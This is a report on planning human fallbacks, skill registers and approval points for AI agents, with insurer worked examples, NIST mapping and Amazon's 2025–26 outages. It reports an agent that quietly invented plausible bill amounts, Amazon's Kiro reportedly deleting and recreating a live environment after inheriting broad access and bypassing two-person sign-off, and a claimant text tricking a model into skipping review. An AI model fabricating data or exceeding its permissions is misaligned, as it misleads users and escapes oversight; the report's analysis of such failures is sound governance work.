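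Tan expected a misleading peak where the spar was clamped, so the rule left that area out. Another peak appeared at the opposite end, where the load was attached, which the approved test should have covered but did not. To the study's credit, Tan recorded the limitation and did not adjust the rule to get a pass. However, the same person designed the framework, approved the criteria, reviewed the checking code and made every human judgement, so the study cannot show what happens when an approver and an author disagree.

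### A plain record for one step

Tan's seven fields suit someone who has to justify using AI, but a person taking over from the AI needs the same facts in a different order, plus fields for an owner and a trigger. Here is a record arranged that way for the design program.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Puxue Tan, study lead |
| Performer | Claude Opus 5.5, in a fresh session |
| Inputs | The approved geometry specification and a fixed prompt |
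| Outputs | A program that produces one geometry file, in metres |
| Acceptance test | The program finishes within 120 seconds, and the shape passes 23 checks |
| Approval point | The study lead accepts or rejects the shape on anything the checks don't cover |
| Fallback | An engineer writes the program, which must pass the same test; failing that, the work stops |
| Trigger | Three rejected attempts |

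If a task has no owner, nobody has the authority to accept an imperfect result or stop the work. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes that records may list an agent as the executor of a task, but that an identifiable person or formal role must accept any remaining risk.

Without the **performer** field, a company would have had to search its software to find out which steps had stopped when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June. The field also needs to be filled in carefully. For example, Tan planned to run the model at a "High" reasoning setting, then found that the interface could not enforce it.

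A step can work perfectly on the wrong inputs. In Tan's example, a compliance check runs correctly on false stress values and so proves nothing about the wing. If the agent normally fetched the inputs, a stand-in also has to know where to find them.

If the Outputs field is blank, the engineer who steps in might deliver a good spar design with dimensions in millimetres, and the next program might read them as metres, turning a 2.4-metre spar into one 2.4 kilometres long.

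*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 people with four agent set-ups, all running older models, across 16 office tasks. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it put invented but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet and didn't mention it. An acceptance test that only required the spreadsheet to exist would have passed this work, but comparing the amounts with the totals on a few of the bills would have caught the invention.

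If approval requires only passing the 23 checks, nobody asks whether the shape suits the analysis. Tan warns of a subtler version of this problem, in which a reviewer looks only at the items the software leaves to them. Anything on neither the software's list nor the reviewer's then goes unchecked.

If the fallback field is blank, the organisation finds out only during an outage that it has no fallback. A register that compares records across the organisation can reveal the gap sooner.

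**Trigger.** Without a limit on attempts, the model could keep failing and retrying while the engineer waits. The trigger in the table sets such a limit, but it counts only rejected programs, so if the model never answers, the count stays at zero and the engineer is never called. The record also needs a time limit, like the insurer's ten minutes.

Blank fields accumulate easily. Tan reviewed an April 2026 run of the same analysis, made before the controlled version, and found that none of its 22 items was READY. The earlier record described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but as far as the surviving evidence showed, they were human judgements that nobody had written down. The work may still have been sound. The main calculation balanced almost perfectly, and its record failed because it cited no evidence that the software was valid for the job. But a newcomer taking over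 from that record could not have told which work was sound.

### What process diagrams and responsibility charts leave out

Many organisations already keep some of these facts in process diagrams. The usual standard is Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), which *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2024) describes and extends. A horizontal band called a lane shows who performs a task, and data objects can show its inputs and outputs. A diamond called a gateway marks a decision, such as whether work has passed its test, and an event can act as a timer. The insurer could therefore draw its whole fallback, in which a claim moves from the agent's lane to the handlers' lane if ten minutes pass without an answer. However, the lane shows who does the work, and someone else may be answerable for it.

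Ait and colleagues found further gaps in standard BPMN when agents do the work. It cannot mark a lane as an agent or show how reliable the agent is, except in a text note. Showing that an agent reviews its own work takes an extra looping task, and showing review by another agent or a person takes several extra tasks and gateways. Their extension adds agent lanes, symbols for different kinds of review, and a trust score from 0 to 100. The score is the weakest part, because a single number doesn't show which cases go wrong, and a planner needs to know that when choosing a fallback. An agent that scores 95 might fail on half of all handwritten invoices.

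The diagram also shows less about how an agent works than about how ordinary software does. Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, distinguish automation, which carries out predefined steps exactly, from autonomy, in which an agent chooses how to act within set limits. A diagram of an automated step can double as instructions for doing it by hand. For an agent, the same step may be one box labelled "assess claim", which doesn't show a handler who has to take over how to do the work, so the manual procedure has to be documented separately.

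Fillies, Fillies and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows*, present this division as an advantage. Most of them work for Semtation, which makes the modelling tool they describe. The diagram fixes the order of work, the decisions and the human approvals, while the agent decides how to do its own task. The settings they list for such a task are a prompt, a model and the tools the agent may use, but no fallback. They also let an agent call on a capability without being told whether a single agent or a whole process, including people, provides it. Handlers could therefore replace an agent without any change to the rest of the workflow, but people upstream might not realise that their work now depends on four handlers who can manage 100 claims a day.

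Responsibility charts record who answers for the work, which process diagrams leave out. The common form, RACI, marks each role as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each activity. By convention, several people may be responsible for carrying out a task, but only one is accountable for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes accountability as having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone with a legitimate claim in the work. *HADA* (2025) includes a responsibility chart for AI-assisted loan decisions. Its activities include approving the AI tool for use and handling an ethics concern, and its roles include a chief credit officer, a data scientist and the software system.

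Such a chart has no place for inputs, tests, triggers or fallbacks. When every responsible party is a person, colleagues can often improvise, because a sick employee can at least answer the phone and explain where things stand. If only an agent is listed as "responsible" for a task, the chart doesn't show who does the work if the agent stops. Naming an accountable person helps only if that person can act. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) assigns the payment of an invoice to the finance department even when an agent has validated it, but warns against leaving a person "formally responsible but practically powerless". An accountable manager is in that position if they have no staff who can do the task and no authority to halt the agent.

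### Where firms draw the line between people and agents

Tan bases the boundary mainly on how people or software can check the work. In *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) start from the manual job. They study how staff do it, split it into tasks such as extracting and checking information, and give each agent a defined role, scope, inputs and outputs. People become "orchestrators" who set goals, start the agents, review the results and step in when necessary. Some actions need human approval, depending on risk, uncertainty or business impact, but the guide sets no thresholds.

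The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps while working alongside the agent, give approval only at critical steps or failures, or just observe. The framework recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. An organisation needs to ask what harm an action could do, which these criteria cover and Tan's list does not, as well as Tan's question of how anyone would know that the work was right.

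Wang and colleagues suggest dividing work by what agents do well. In one data-analysis task, an agent could not navigate to the right files. When a person gathered them first, the agent finished correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than a person working alone. But splitting work this finely makes the person and the agent depend on each other, so each one's part needs its own fallback.

Bandara and colleagues applied their guide to small tourism businesses, where office staff used to read booking emails, check activities and transport, and compile a daily plan. Agents now do this, and a coordinator reviews the plan. The guide lists efficiency among its criteria for success but reports no measurements. The transport agent's instructions require contingency options for bad weather, road disruption or a missing vehicle, but the guide has no such plan for the failure of the agents themselves.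 In the sample schedule, the first customers land at Rovaniemi airport at 7:05am. If the planning agent is down that morning, somebody has to work out from the emails who is meeting them, and the guide does not assign this task to anyone.

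## A register of human and agent skills that flags missing fallbacks

The Rovaniemi firm would be more likely to spot its gap if it kept a register listing every critical step, the agent that performs it, and whoever could do the work instead. A register also makes it easier to spot problems that are hard to see in separate records. For example, two steps that use the same model will both stop if that model fails, and both may list the same four people as the fallback.

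To build this register, a company has to join two lists that different departments usually keep. Personnel departments catalogue what people can do and IT departments catalogue agents, each using its own vocabulary and software, according to *The Agentic Age Needs A Cognitive Operating Model* by the research and advisory company Forrester.

### Products and proposals that join the lists

Some software companies already sell a joint list of people and agents. According to the blog article *HR Puts AI Agents Into the Workforce Map*, Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, announced in May 2026 that its Agent System of Record was generally available. It records agents alongside the company's structure, skills and budgets, and gives each agent an owner. Microsoft's Agent 365 is a registry of agents that costs $15 per user per month, with the licence assigned to the person who sponsors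 or manages them. The article relies mostly on the vendors' own descriptions, and its account of these products does not cover who does the work if an agent stops.

The article also proposes its own register, with linked records for capability, authority, capacity, cost, risk and career moves. The capacity record includes agents' failure rates and the work of reviewing them and handling exceptions, but it doesn't cover the potentially large workload that would return to people if all the agents stopped at once. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, reports that its agents for employee services resolved 91% of cases without reassigning them. A team sized for the other 9% would face about 11 times its usual workload if those agents stopped.

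Forrester wants companies to define each skill independently of who performs it and keep one registry for people and agents. Software could then assign each task by proficiency, availability or cost. Google's 2026 patent, *Unified Management System for a Hybrid Workforce of Human and Computational Agents*, describes a similar system that would route tasks to people or agents and manage agents much like staff, from onboarding to departure. Neither proposal includes results from a company that has tried it. A shared definition would help a planner find someone who can do an agent's job, but that person may finish only a few dozen cases in the time the agent handles hundreds.

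Some open-source software already uses a format that records human and agent skills together, and Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill improve-skill* reproduces the instructions for it. Each record must include a human description of the skill and can also include an agent description, so nobody can list a skill that only agents have. This is a good rule for critical steps. However, the format describes levels of ability without recording which people have reached them, and it has no field for a fallback.

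Matching skills by name can mislead. In an example from *HR Puts AI Agents Into the Workforce Map*, a company lists an employee under "payroll administration" and an agent under "payroll case support". The agent can look up policy, calculate an adjustment and draft a message. The employee also knows the union rules, local law and the payroll calendar. A planner who matched only the labels could not tell which tasks each can do, so a register of fallbacks has to match people and agents for each step of the work.

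### What an agent skill file contains

The agents' side of the register can start from their skill files. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out a common format, a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md. The file must give the skill's name in up to 64 characters and describe what the skill does and when to use it in up to 1,024. It may also include a licence, technical requirements, a list of approved tools, and any other labels in a "metadata" field. The instructions follow in ordinary text. The specification recommends including steps, examples and common edge cases, but doesn't require them.

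When an agent starts, it reads the names and descriptions of all its skills, and it uses the descriptions to choose one for each task (*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, 2026). It loads the full instructions only after choosing. One public platform has more than 700,000 skill files, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

A file can therefore meet the specification without an owner, an approval point or a fallback, and many files leave out much more. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) found step-by-step instructions in 49.2% of the files it examined, guidance on errors in 18.5%, and guidance on ambiguous situations in 10.5%. The more carefully curated library described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) does better. Of its 163 skills for research work, 126 give an explicit procedure or decision rule and 84 include checks or caveats.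 These are probably undercounts, because the method relied on keywords in headings.

Even a detailed skill file may be a poor manual procedure. The scientific library contains 1,489 blocks of code, mostly Python or shell commands. An agent can run these directly, but a person who takes over during an outage may not be able to read them.

When skill files cover failure, they usually leave recovery to the agent. Zhou and colleagues include fallbacks in the know-how that skills hold, but they mean know-how for the agent. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) contains a template with a section headed "If A Failure Happens", which instructs the agent to stop, inspect its latest output, match the error to a list of known failures, apply the fix and check again. The section includes no person to contact. Such instructions are still worth having, since *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream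 Utility* (2026) found that useful skills link their procedures to recovery and to checks on the final result. But nobody can follow them if the agent is down, and they don't help if the agent hasn't noticed its mistake.

### What 557 healthcare skills showed

In healthcare, a missing fallback could hurt someone. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 557 of the 58,159 skills listed on the ClawHub platform on 20 April 2026. One AI model picked out the healthcare skills and another classified each file. The table shows how much autonomy the skills give an agent, and how many could influence or drive a clinical decision.

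| Autonomy level | Skills | Could influence or drive clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| L1, passive tool | 38 | 2 |
| L2, active assistant | 167 | 103 |
| L3, delegated executor | 244 | 130 |
| L4, supervised actor | 107 | 71 |
| L5, autonomous agent | 1 | 1 |

At L3, an agent completes a bounded digital task, such as summarising records or producing an assessment. More than half of all the skills (307) could influence or drive a clinical decision, yet only 163 include a disclaimer or state their scope. Ordinary measures of technical risk, which are based on access to data and the power to change systems, rate eight skills as critical. They miss much of the clinical risk because a skill that only produces text can still lead a patient to the wrong decision.

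The study didn't record whether a file names a fallback or an owner, so the number of the 557 files that name a fallback is unknown. It is probably small, since the format doesn't require one and fewer than a fifth of files in the more general study covered errors at all. The closest thing the study recorded was a disclaimer that refers the user to a professional, such as a doctor, but a referral doesn't mean that one is available.

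The only L5 skill, an emergency guardian for someone who may be unable to respond, shows why fallbacks matter. It can record events, broadcast a location, notify contacts and call for help. If the agent stops, the user may be unconscious and not notice. A suitable fallback, such as a phone timer that calls a relative unless the user cancels it, would have to work without a model.

These findings provide little evidence about hospitals. The most popular skill had been installed only 230 times, patients and consumers were the largest group of intended users, and five contributors wrote a third of the collection. Xu and colleagues also judged the skills from their files and didn't observe anyone using them.

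### The gap check

When one register lists both human and agent skills, a planner can check each critical step for a missing fallback. The planner first looks for a human skill, meaning that a named person or group can do the step to a stated standard without the agent.

1. List the agent skill, model and supplier that the step depends on.
2. Find a human skill or another fallback. If there is none, flag the step.
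3. **Staffed:** cross off anyone who could not start in time.
4. **Authorised:** cross off anyone without the necessary licence, login or spending limit.
5. **Practised:** cross off anyone who has not recently done the step to standard without the agent.
6. **Large enough:** add up what the remaining people can do, subtract what they must do for other steps that would stop at the same time, and compare the result with the work that can't wait. If it falls short, flag the step.
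7. For every flag, name the person who must close the gap and set a date, or name the executive who accepts the risk.

An answer of "don't know" should count as a failure. How recent the practice must be depends on how quickly the skill decays.

The tests need adapting when the fallback is another model or ordinary software. Someone must be able to switch it on, it must have permission to see the data, and it must have recently handled real cases at the required volume. A safe stop passes if the work can wait longer than the longest outage the company plans for.

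### Two days without the agent

Suppose a home insurer receives 900 claims a day. Its agent can assess up to 1,200, and six adjusters can each assess 25 by hand, or 150 between them. If the agent is down for two days:

backlog = days down × (daily claims − claims done by hand) = 2 × (900 − 150) = 1,500 claims

When the agent returns, it has to keep up with new claims and can use only its spare capacity on the old ones:

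days to clear = backlog ÷ (agent's daily limit − daily claims) = 1,500 ÷ (1,200 − 900) = 5 days

This assumes that the adjusters go back to other work. If they keep assessing claims, the backlog clears in three and a third days. The agent's spare capacity makes a bigger difference. If the agent could assess only 1,000 claims a day, the backlog would take 15 days to clear without the adjusters, and at 900 a day it would never clear.

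To avoid any backlog, the insurer would need 36 adjusters, six times as many as it has. But suppose only 10% of claims are urgent, such as those from families whose homes are flooded, and the rest can wait a week. Four adjusters could handle those 90 urgent claims a day, so having six leaves some room for absences. The other claims wait less than two days if the insurer takes them in order of arrival. The same six adjusters could cope with a week-long outage, but not with an order like the June directive, which had no end date, because the backlog would grow by 750 claims every day.

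All this depends on knowing which claims are urgent. If the agent normally sorts them, the adjusters have to do that too. Six adjusters work a total of 48 hours in a day, and skimming 900 claims at two minutes each would take 30 of them. In the remaining 18 hours, they could assess only 56 of the 90 urgent claims. Sorting is therefore a critical step of its own. A simple fallback would be a box on the claim form that customers tick if their home is uninhabitable, so that ordinary software could put those claims first.

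It also matters that the tests are applied in sequence, each only to the people who passed the one before. Suppose one of the six adjusters is on leave, another has no emergency login, and a third hasn't assessed a claim without the agent for a year. If the insurer ran each test separately on all six, five would pass each test, enough to assess 125 claims a day. But only three pass all the tests, and they can assess just 75. The insurer would think it had capacity to spare when it was 15 urgent claims a day short.

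Now suppose the insurer also uses the same model to approve 80 emergency repairs a day, that each takes as long as a claim, and that the listed fallback is the same six adjusters. The two steps together need seven adjusters, one more than the insurer employs. The register would look like this:

| Step | Listed fallback | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort claims by urgency | None | Nobody has time to do it by hand | Flag |
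| Assess urgent claims | Six adjusters | Three pass every test; they can do 75 of 90 | Flag |
| Assess other claims | Hold for up to a week | Works for outages of up to a week | Pass, with that limit |
| Approve emergency repairs | The same six adjusters | None to spare | Flag |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. Giving the second adjuster a login would raise the number of people who pass to four, which is enough for the urgent claims. The repairs need more people or a different fallback.

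### What the NIST framework covers

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supports much of this check. The table matches the check to the provisions in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

| Part of the check | Relevant provisions |
|---|---|
| List the agents | Govern 1.6: keep an inventory of AI systems |
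| Find a fallback | Govern 6.2: have contingency processes for high-risk third-party AI; Manage 2.1: consider viable alternatives without AI |
| Staffed and authorised | Govern 2.1 and 3.2: document roles and distinguish the duties of people who work with or oversee AI |
| Practised | Map 3.4: define and assess operators' proficiency |
| Large enough | No specific provision |
| Name who fixes or accepts the gap | Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility for risk decisions; Manage 1.3 and 1.4: plan responses and document the remaining risk |

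Manage 2.4 calls for companies to assign responsibility for bypassing or deactivating a system that performs badly. NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, suggests backup systems, thresholds for activating a bypass and criteria for redeploying repaired systems. Such a threshold could serve as the trigger for switching to a fallback.

The clearest advice on fallbacks is in NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI. It recommends identifying fallbacks where a company relies too heavily on a supplier, deciding who owns the response to an incident, and rehearsing the plan regularly. It also tells companies to test their fallbacks, which "may include manual processing". The guidance doesn't explain how to calculate how much manual processing is enough, so a company could follow it and still have six adjusters when it needs 36.

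Map 3.4 concerns how well operators understand the AI system's performance and trustworthiness. An adjuster could score highly on that and still be unable to assess a claim alone. The 2024 guidance helps a little by recommending that companies keep tests of human proficiency separate from tests of the AI. The register therefore shouldn't count an adjuster's results while working with the agent as evidence of what the adjuster can do without it.

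Once the check has flagged a gap, the home insurer can choose from four responses given by NIST: reduce the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. It could train more adjusters, pay an outside firm to take urgent claims during an outage, stop using the agent for urgent claims, or leave things as they are. An outside firm needs the same tests as the insurer's own staff. If the firm has promised the same adjusters to ten insurers that all use one model, all ten may call on the same day when that model has an outage.

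Accepting the risk can be reasonable, particularly when the gap is small or temporary. But the manager who runs the step has an incentive to accept it to save money. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for these decisions, and the playbook suggests recording which risks the company has accepted. An executive who signs off on a gap of 15 urgent claims a day will at least know how large it is.

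NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Govern 3.2, which covers the division of roles between people and AI, is under a heading about diversity, so a register that cites it by number may need updating.

### Whether a step needs an owner

In *Skills Are Shared Operational Language*, a newsletter issue published with the firm Snap Synapse, Sam Rogers suggests replacing the word "owner" in responsibility charts with "Required Skill". The cell under that heading could then hold a person's name or an agent's name, or show a gap that needs filling.

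Rogers argues that "owner" assumes work belongs to a person or team, often because it always has. An owner's name doesn't show whether anyone there can do the work. This criticism is fair, and it applies to fallbacks. A chart that lists the head of claims as the owner of urgent claims looks complete even if all the adjusters have left. If the chart instead listed who has the required skill, that cell would be empty.

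When the cell names an agent, no person has to answer for a wrong payment. NIST's playbook suggests documenting "who is ultimately responsible for the decisions of the AI" and making a specific team and individual responsible for managing AI risks. A separate NIST comparison with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 links NIST's contingency provision to the standard's controls on allocating responsibilities and on suppliers. *HR Puts AI Agents Into the Workforce Map* strongly favours joint lists, but it also says that "someone has to be named".

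Rogers's own example supports this. Twice a week, four AI models check a reference guide to AI products. No model may check its own maker's products, and a change goes forward only if at least three models agree. Rogers, who maintains the guide, then decides what to publish. Most people would say this makes Rogers the workflow's owner, although the newsletter describes it as a workflow that neither side owns. The newsletter also doesn't mention who would decide if Rogers were ill.

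The disagreement mostly disappears once the record has separate fields for ability and accountability. This is how the home insurer might record its urgent claims:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Required skill | Assess an urgent home claim to the written standard |
| Who performs it now | The claims agent |
| Who else can perform it | Six named adjusters, of whom three pass every test |
| Step owner | The head of claims, with a named deputy |
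| Gap | 15 urgent claims a day |
| Decision | The IT manager restores one adjuster's login by Friday; the chief operating officer accepts the risk until then |

The answers to Rogers's question go in the first three fields, and the step owner must keep them accurate. If the insurer replaces the agent with another model, the second field changes but the owner stays the same.

The insurer could also put some of this in the skill file, because the metadata field accepts any label. A reference to the register entry would be safer than a person's name, because people copy skill files between departments and a copy could carry the name of someone who has never heard of the new use. The format doesn't require software to act on such a label, so adding one wouldn't start the fallback.

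### Why a listed skill is no guarantee

A register entry doesn't prove that a skill exists. Skills data can be stale, incomplete or inflated, especially when employees report their own abilities. Rogers argues in *Skills Are Bets, Not Gates* that even a genuine skill only improves the odds of a good result. A certified accessibility auditor can inspect a website thoroughly and still miss a fault that makes it unusable for a particular visitor with low vision, who would notice it within seconds. Rogers expects companies to mistake skills for guarantees with agents too, installing a skill and then trusting whatever the agent produces.

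*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) says that a skill file can mislead an agent when its assumptions don't fit the task. O'Reilly's *Agent skills work but the research shows most teams are building them* warns that skill files written by agents themselves often cover the main path but miss edge cases and exceptions. Those cases are likely to reach a person, so the fallback may need more skill than the description of the agent's work suggests.

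The objection is a good reason to record evidence beside each skill, such as the date and result of the last claims an adjuster assessed alone. It also means the insurer should plan for some of its fallback to fail. Suppose the insurer needs four adjusters during an outage, and each has an 80% chance of being available and up to standard that day. If the chances are independent, a list of six adjusters will provide at least four about 90% of the time, and a list of eight about 99% of the time.

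In practice the chances aren't independent. Adjusters take holidays in the same weeks, and a storm that floods customers' homes would bring more claims and might also keep staff from getting to work. If claims doubled to 1,800 and 20% were urgent, the insurer would need 15 adjusters for the urgent ones alone. The check should use figures for a bad day as well as an average one.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a register like this works. The products on sale show that companies can list people and agents together, and the NIST guidance supports most of the individual checks. But none of the vendor or analyst accounts described here reports a company using a joint list to find a missing fallback, or compares how companies with and without such a list coped in an outage. A small company with a dozen critical steps could get much of the benefit from a spreadsheet, provided somebody keeps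 it up to date and staff can open it when the agent is down.

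## Amazon's approval rules after outages linked to AI coding tools

A register shows who could do an agent's work if the agent stopped, but it doesn't prevent a working agent from doing damage. Organisations mostly rely on approval points to prevent such damage. Amazon tightened its approval rules after outages in December 2025 and March 2026, though the company and the press disagree about how much AI was to blame.

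### The Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing, went down in mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked the outage to Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, engineers let Kiro make changes to the system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

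Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February 2026, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon also said that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live system.

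The two accounts overlap despite the dispute, since both point to permissions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. According to the newspaper's sources, as reported in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the AI tools had the same permissions as staff, but their output did not get the approval that a person's work would normally need. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent failures, describes Kiro as inheriting the engineer's access and so bypassing the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems.

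Amazon is right that an engineer with that access could have deleted the environment by hand. But if the press account is correct, a rule meant to make a second person review the change did not constrain the agent. Amazon responded with "mandatory peer review for production access", where production means the live systems that customers use. This makes sense whichever account is true.

### The retail outages

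*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four severe incidents hit Amazon's shopping website within a week in early March 2026. During one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. The Financial Times saw both versions.

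Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also conceded that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

According to Amazon, the AI tool only gave advice, and a person acted on it. If so, an approval rule that covered only an agent's own actions or code written by AI would have let this change through. Only a check on every change to an important system, whoever made it, could have caught it.

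Reports differ on what Amazon required next. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's technology, reportedly told staff that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon denies having such a rule, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Internal documents also describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it, NDTV reports.

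Both could be true, because Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools", and a rule covering every change to 335 systems is not specifically about AI. That rule is also the better one, given what Amazon says went wrong. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), from October, would fit this reading. It presents a revised job guideline in which the outcome of an engineer's work matters most, not the tools used.

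More review requires more reviewers, but Quinn (2026) argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon has been laying off the kind of staff peer review depends on. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Experienced engineers may already be short of time. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, cited by Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them.

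### How to design an approval point

AWS gives its customers more detail than Amazon gave about its own rules. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sorts an agent's actions by risk. Read-only actions need no approval. Low-risk changes need one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

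At the travel insurer, the agent could therefore look up a policy freely, but would need a reviewer's approval to add a note to a claim file. At 400 claims a day, reviewers would have many notes to check, but AWS allows them to approve a narrow, routine operation once and then let the agent repeat it. Adding a note to an open claim would qualify, but paying any lost-bag claim would not, because that would remove human judgement from a whole class of payments. These standing permissions also need to expire or come up for review, or an agent may keep using one long after the reason for it has gone.

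Ordinary software should make the final decision about an action's tier. If a language model decides after reading the claim, a dishonest claimant can write "routine, low-risk payment" in the covering letter and perhaps avoid review. AWS also recommends looking at the circumstances of a request, such as its timing and frequency. A rule that counts recent claims would catch three £990 claims from the same customer in one week, which a fixed £1,000 threshold would miss.

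Here is how the insurer might set up the approval point for a hospital claim, which has to be settled within an hour.

| Design decision | Rule for a hospital claim above £1,000 |
|---|---|
| What waits | The promise to pay; the agent may go on reading documents |
| What the approver sees | The medical letter, the policy limit, the proposed amount, the agent's reasons, and the consequences of a mistake |
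| Possible answers | Approve, reject, ask for a document, or refer to a specialist |
| Time limit | Ten minutes |
| Substitute approver | A named deputy, who gets another ten minutes |
| If nobody answers | Ordinary software promises the hospital up to £2,000 and alerts the head of claims |
| Record | Who decided, when the request arrived, when they answered, and why |

AWS warns that a reviewer who sees only the proposed action can do little more than approve it without scrutiny. The reviewer should see the medical letter before the agent's conclusion, so that they form their own judgement.

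Approvers often need more options than yes and no. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of office work in which AI agents acting as finance, legal and procurement approvers can also ask for documents, require someone else's approval first, or find that a rule doesn't apply. Some cases leave out a fact that a rule depends on, to see whether the approver notices. The models tested had trouble committing to a decision, among other weaknesses, which is a reason for caution about using a model as the substitute approver.

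The rule for what happens when no approver responds matters most when things go wrong. AWS suggests passing the request to another reviewer or a manager and, if nobody responds in time, usually blocking the action. Blocking works for lost bags but not for hospital cases, where it could delay treatment. Approving automatically would be worse in most cases, because payments would go through unchecked whenever the approvers were away. The £2,000 promise in the table is a compromise: the insurer decides beforehand how much it is willing to lose to avoid delaying treatment.

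### The A2H protocol's suspended state

An agent also needs a way to find an approver and wait for the answer. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a communication protocol for this. Each person has a "Human Card" listing their role, skills, contact details and availability. The agent contacts someone when its confidence in the next action falls below a set level, when the action is irreversible, or when it is repeating steps without making progress.

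The protocol has four kinds of message. A notification lets the agent carry on. A request for clarification or for missing information pauses the task that needs the answer. A permission request stops the agent completely, putting it in a "suspended" state until the approver allows or denies the action.

Liang and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated fault in a shop's checkout service. The agent searches the cards for an available engineer who knows the software and finds Bob. It asks him which of two configuration files to change, and he picks one. Before restarting the live system, the agent suspends itself and sends Bob the changes with a button marked "Approve Restart", which he clicks after reading them.

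The demonstration usefully illustrates the sequence but leaves out the difficult cases. Bob answers, so it doesn't show what would happen if he didn't, and the protocol sets no time limit. He also approves a change he helped choose, and nobody else reviews it. The card marks him as available but doesn't show that he has the authority or recent practice that the register in the previous section would check.

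Waiting for approval is also a technical problem. A2H lets an agent either hold its session open or save its progress and shut down until the reply arrives. It uses the open session for permission requests, although Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this ties up resources and that people may take hours to reply. Saving progress looks safer for long waits, since a crash would not lose the work. AWS warns that one of its services ends a session after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer stops the agent from answering health checks. An approval given after 20 minutes would then arrive too late for the agent to act on it.

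### Why reviewers start approving everything

AWS says that sending every agent action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". At the insurer, for example, a handler who had to approve all 400 claims in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, but assessing a claim by hand takes 19 minutes. If only claims over £1,000 needed approval, and there were 40 of those a day, the handler would have 12 minutes for each.

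Careful review takes conscientiousness as well as time. If the agent gets 98% of claims right, a reviewer who approves everything unread is also right 98% of the time, finishes early and delays nobody. A careful reviewer spends most of the day confirming that nothing is wrong, and may annoy colleagues by holding up good claims.

One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". In June, three months after the retail outages, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reported that the company's top security engineer considered the model of human review broken because people are inconsistent. This view seems at odds with Amazon's recent decision to add more human review, although requiring two reviews of a change to a critical system is much narrower than having a person review everything.

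The available numbers describe reviewers' habits better than their accuracy. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project, according to TechTarget. Nolan also cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent coding test. Careful reviewers can evidently find faults that an automatic test misses. But neither result gives the share of an agent's errors that reviewers catch in daily work, and the insurer needs that share to know what its approval point is worth:

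errors that get through = agent's errors × (1 − share the reviewers catch)

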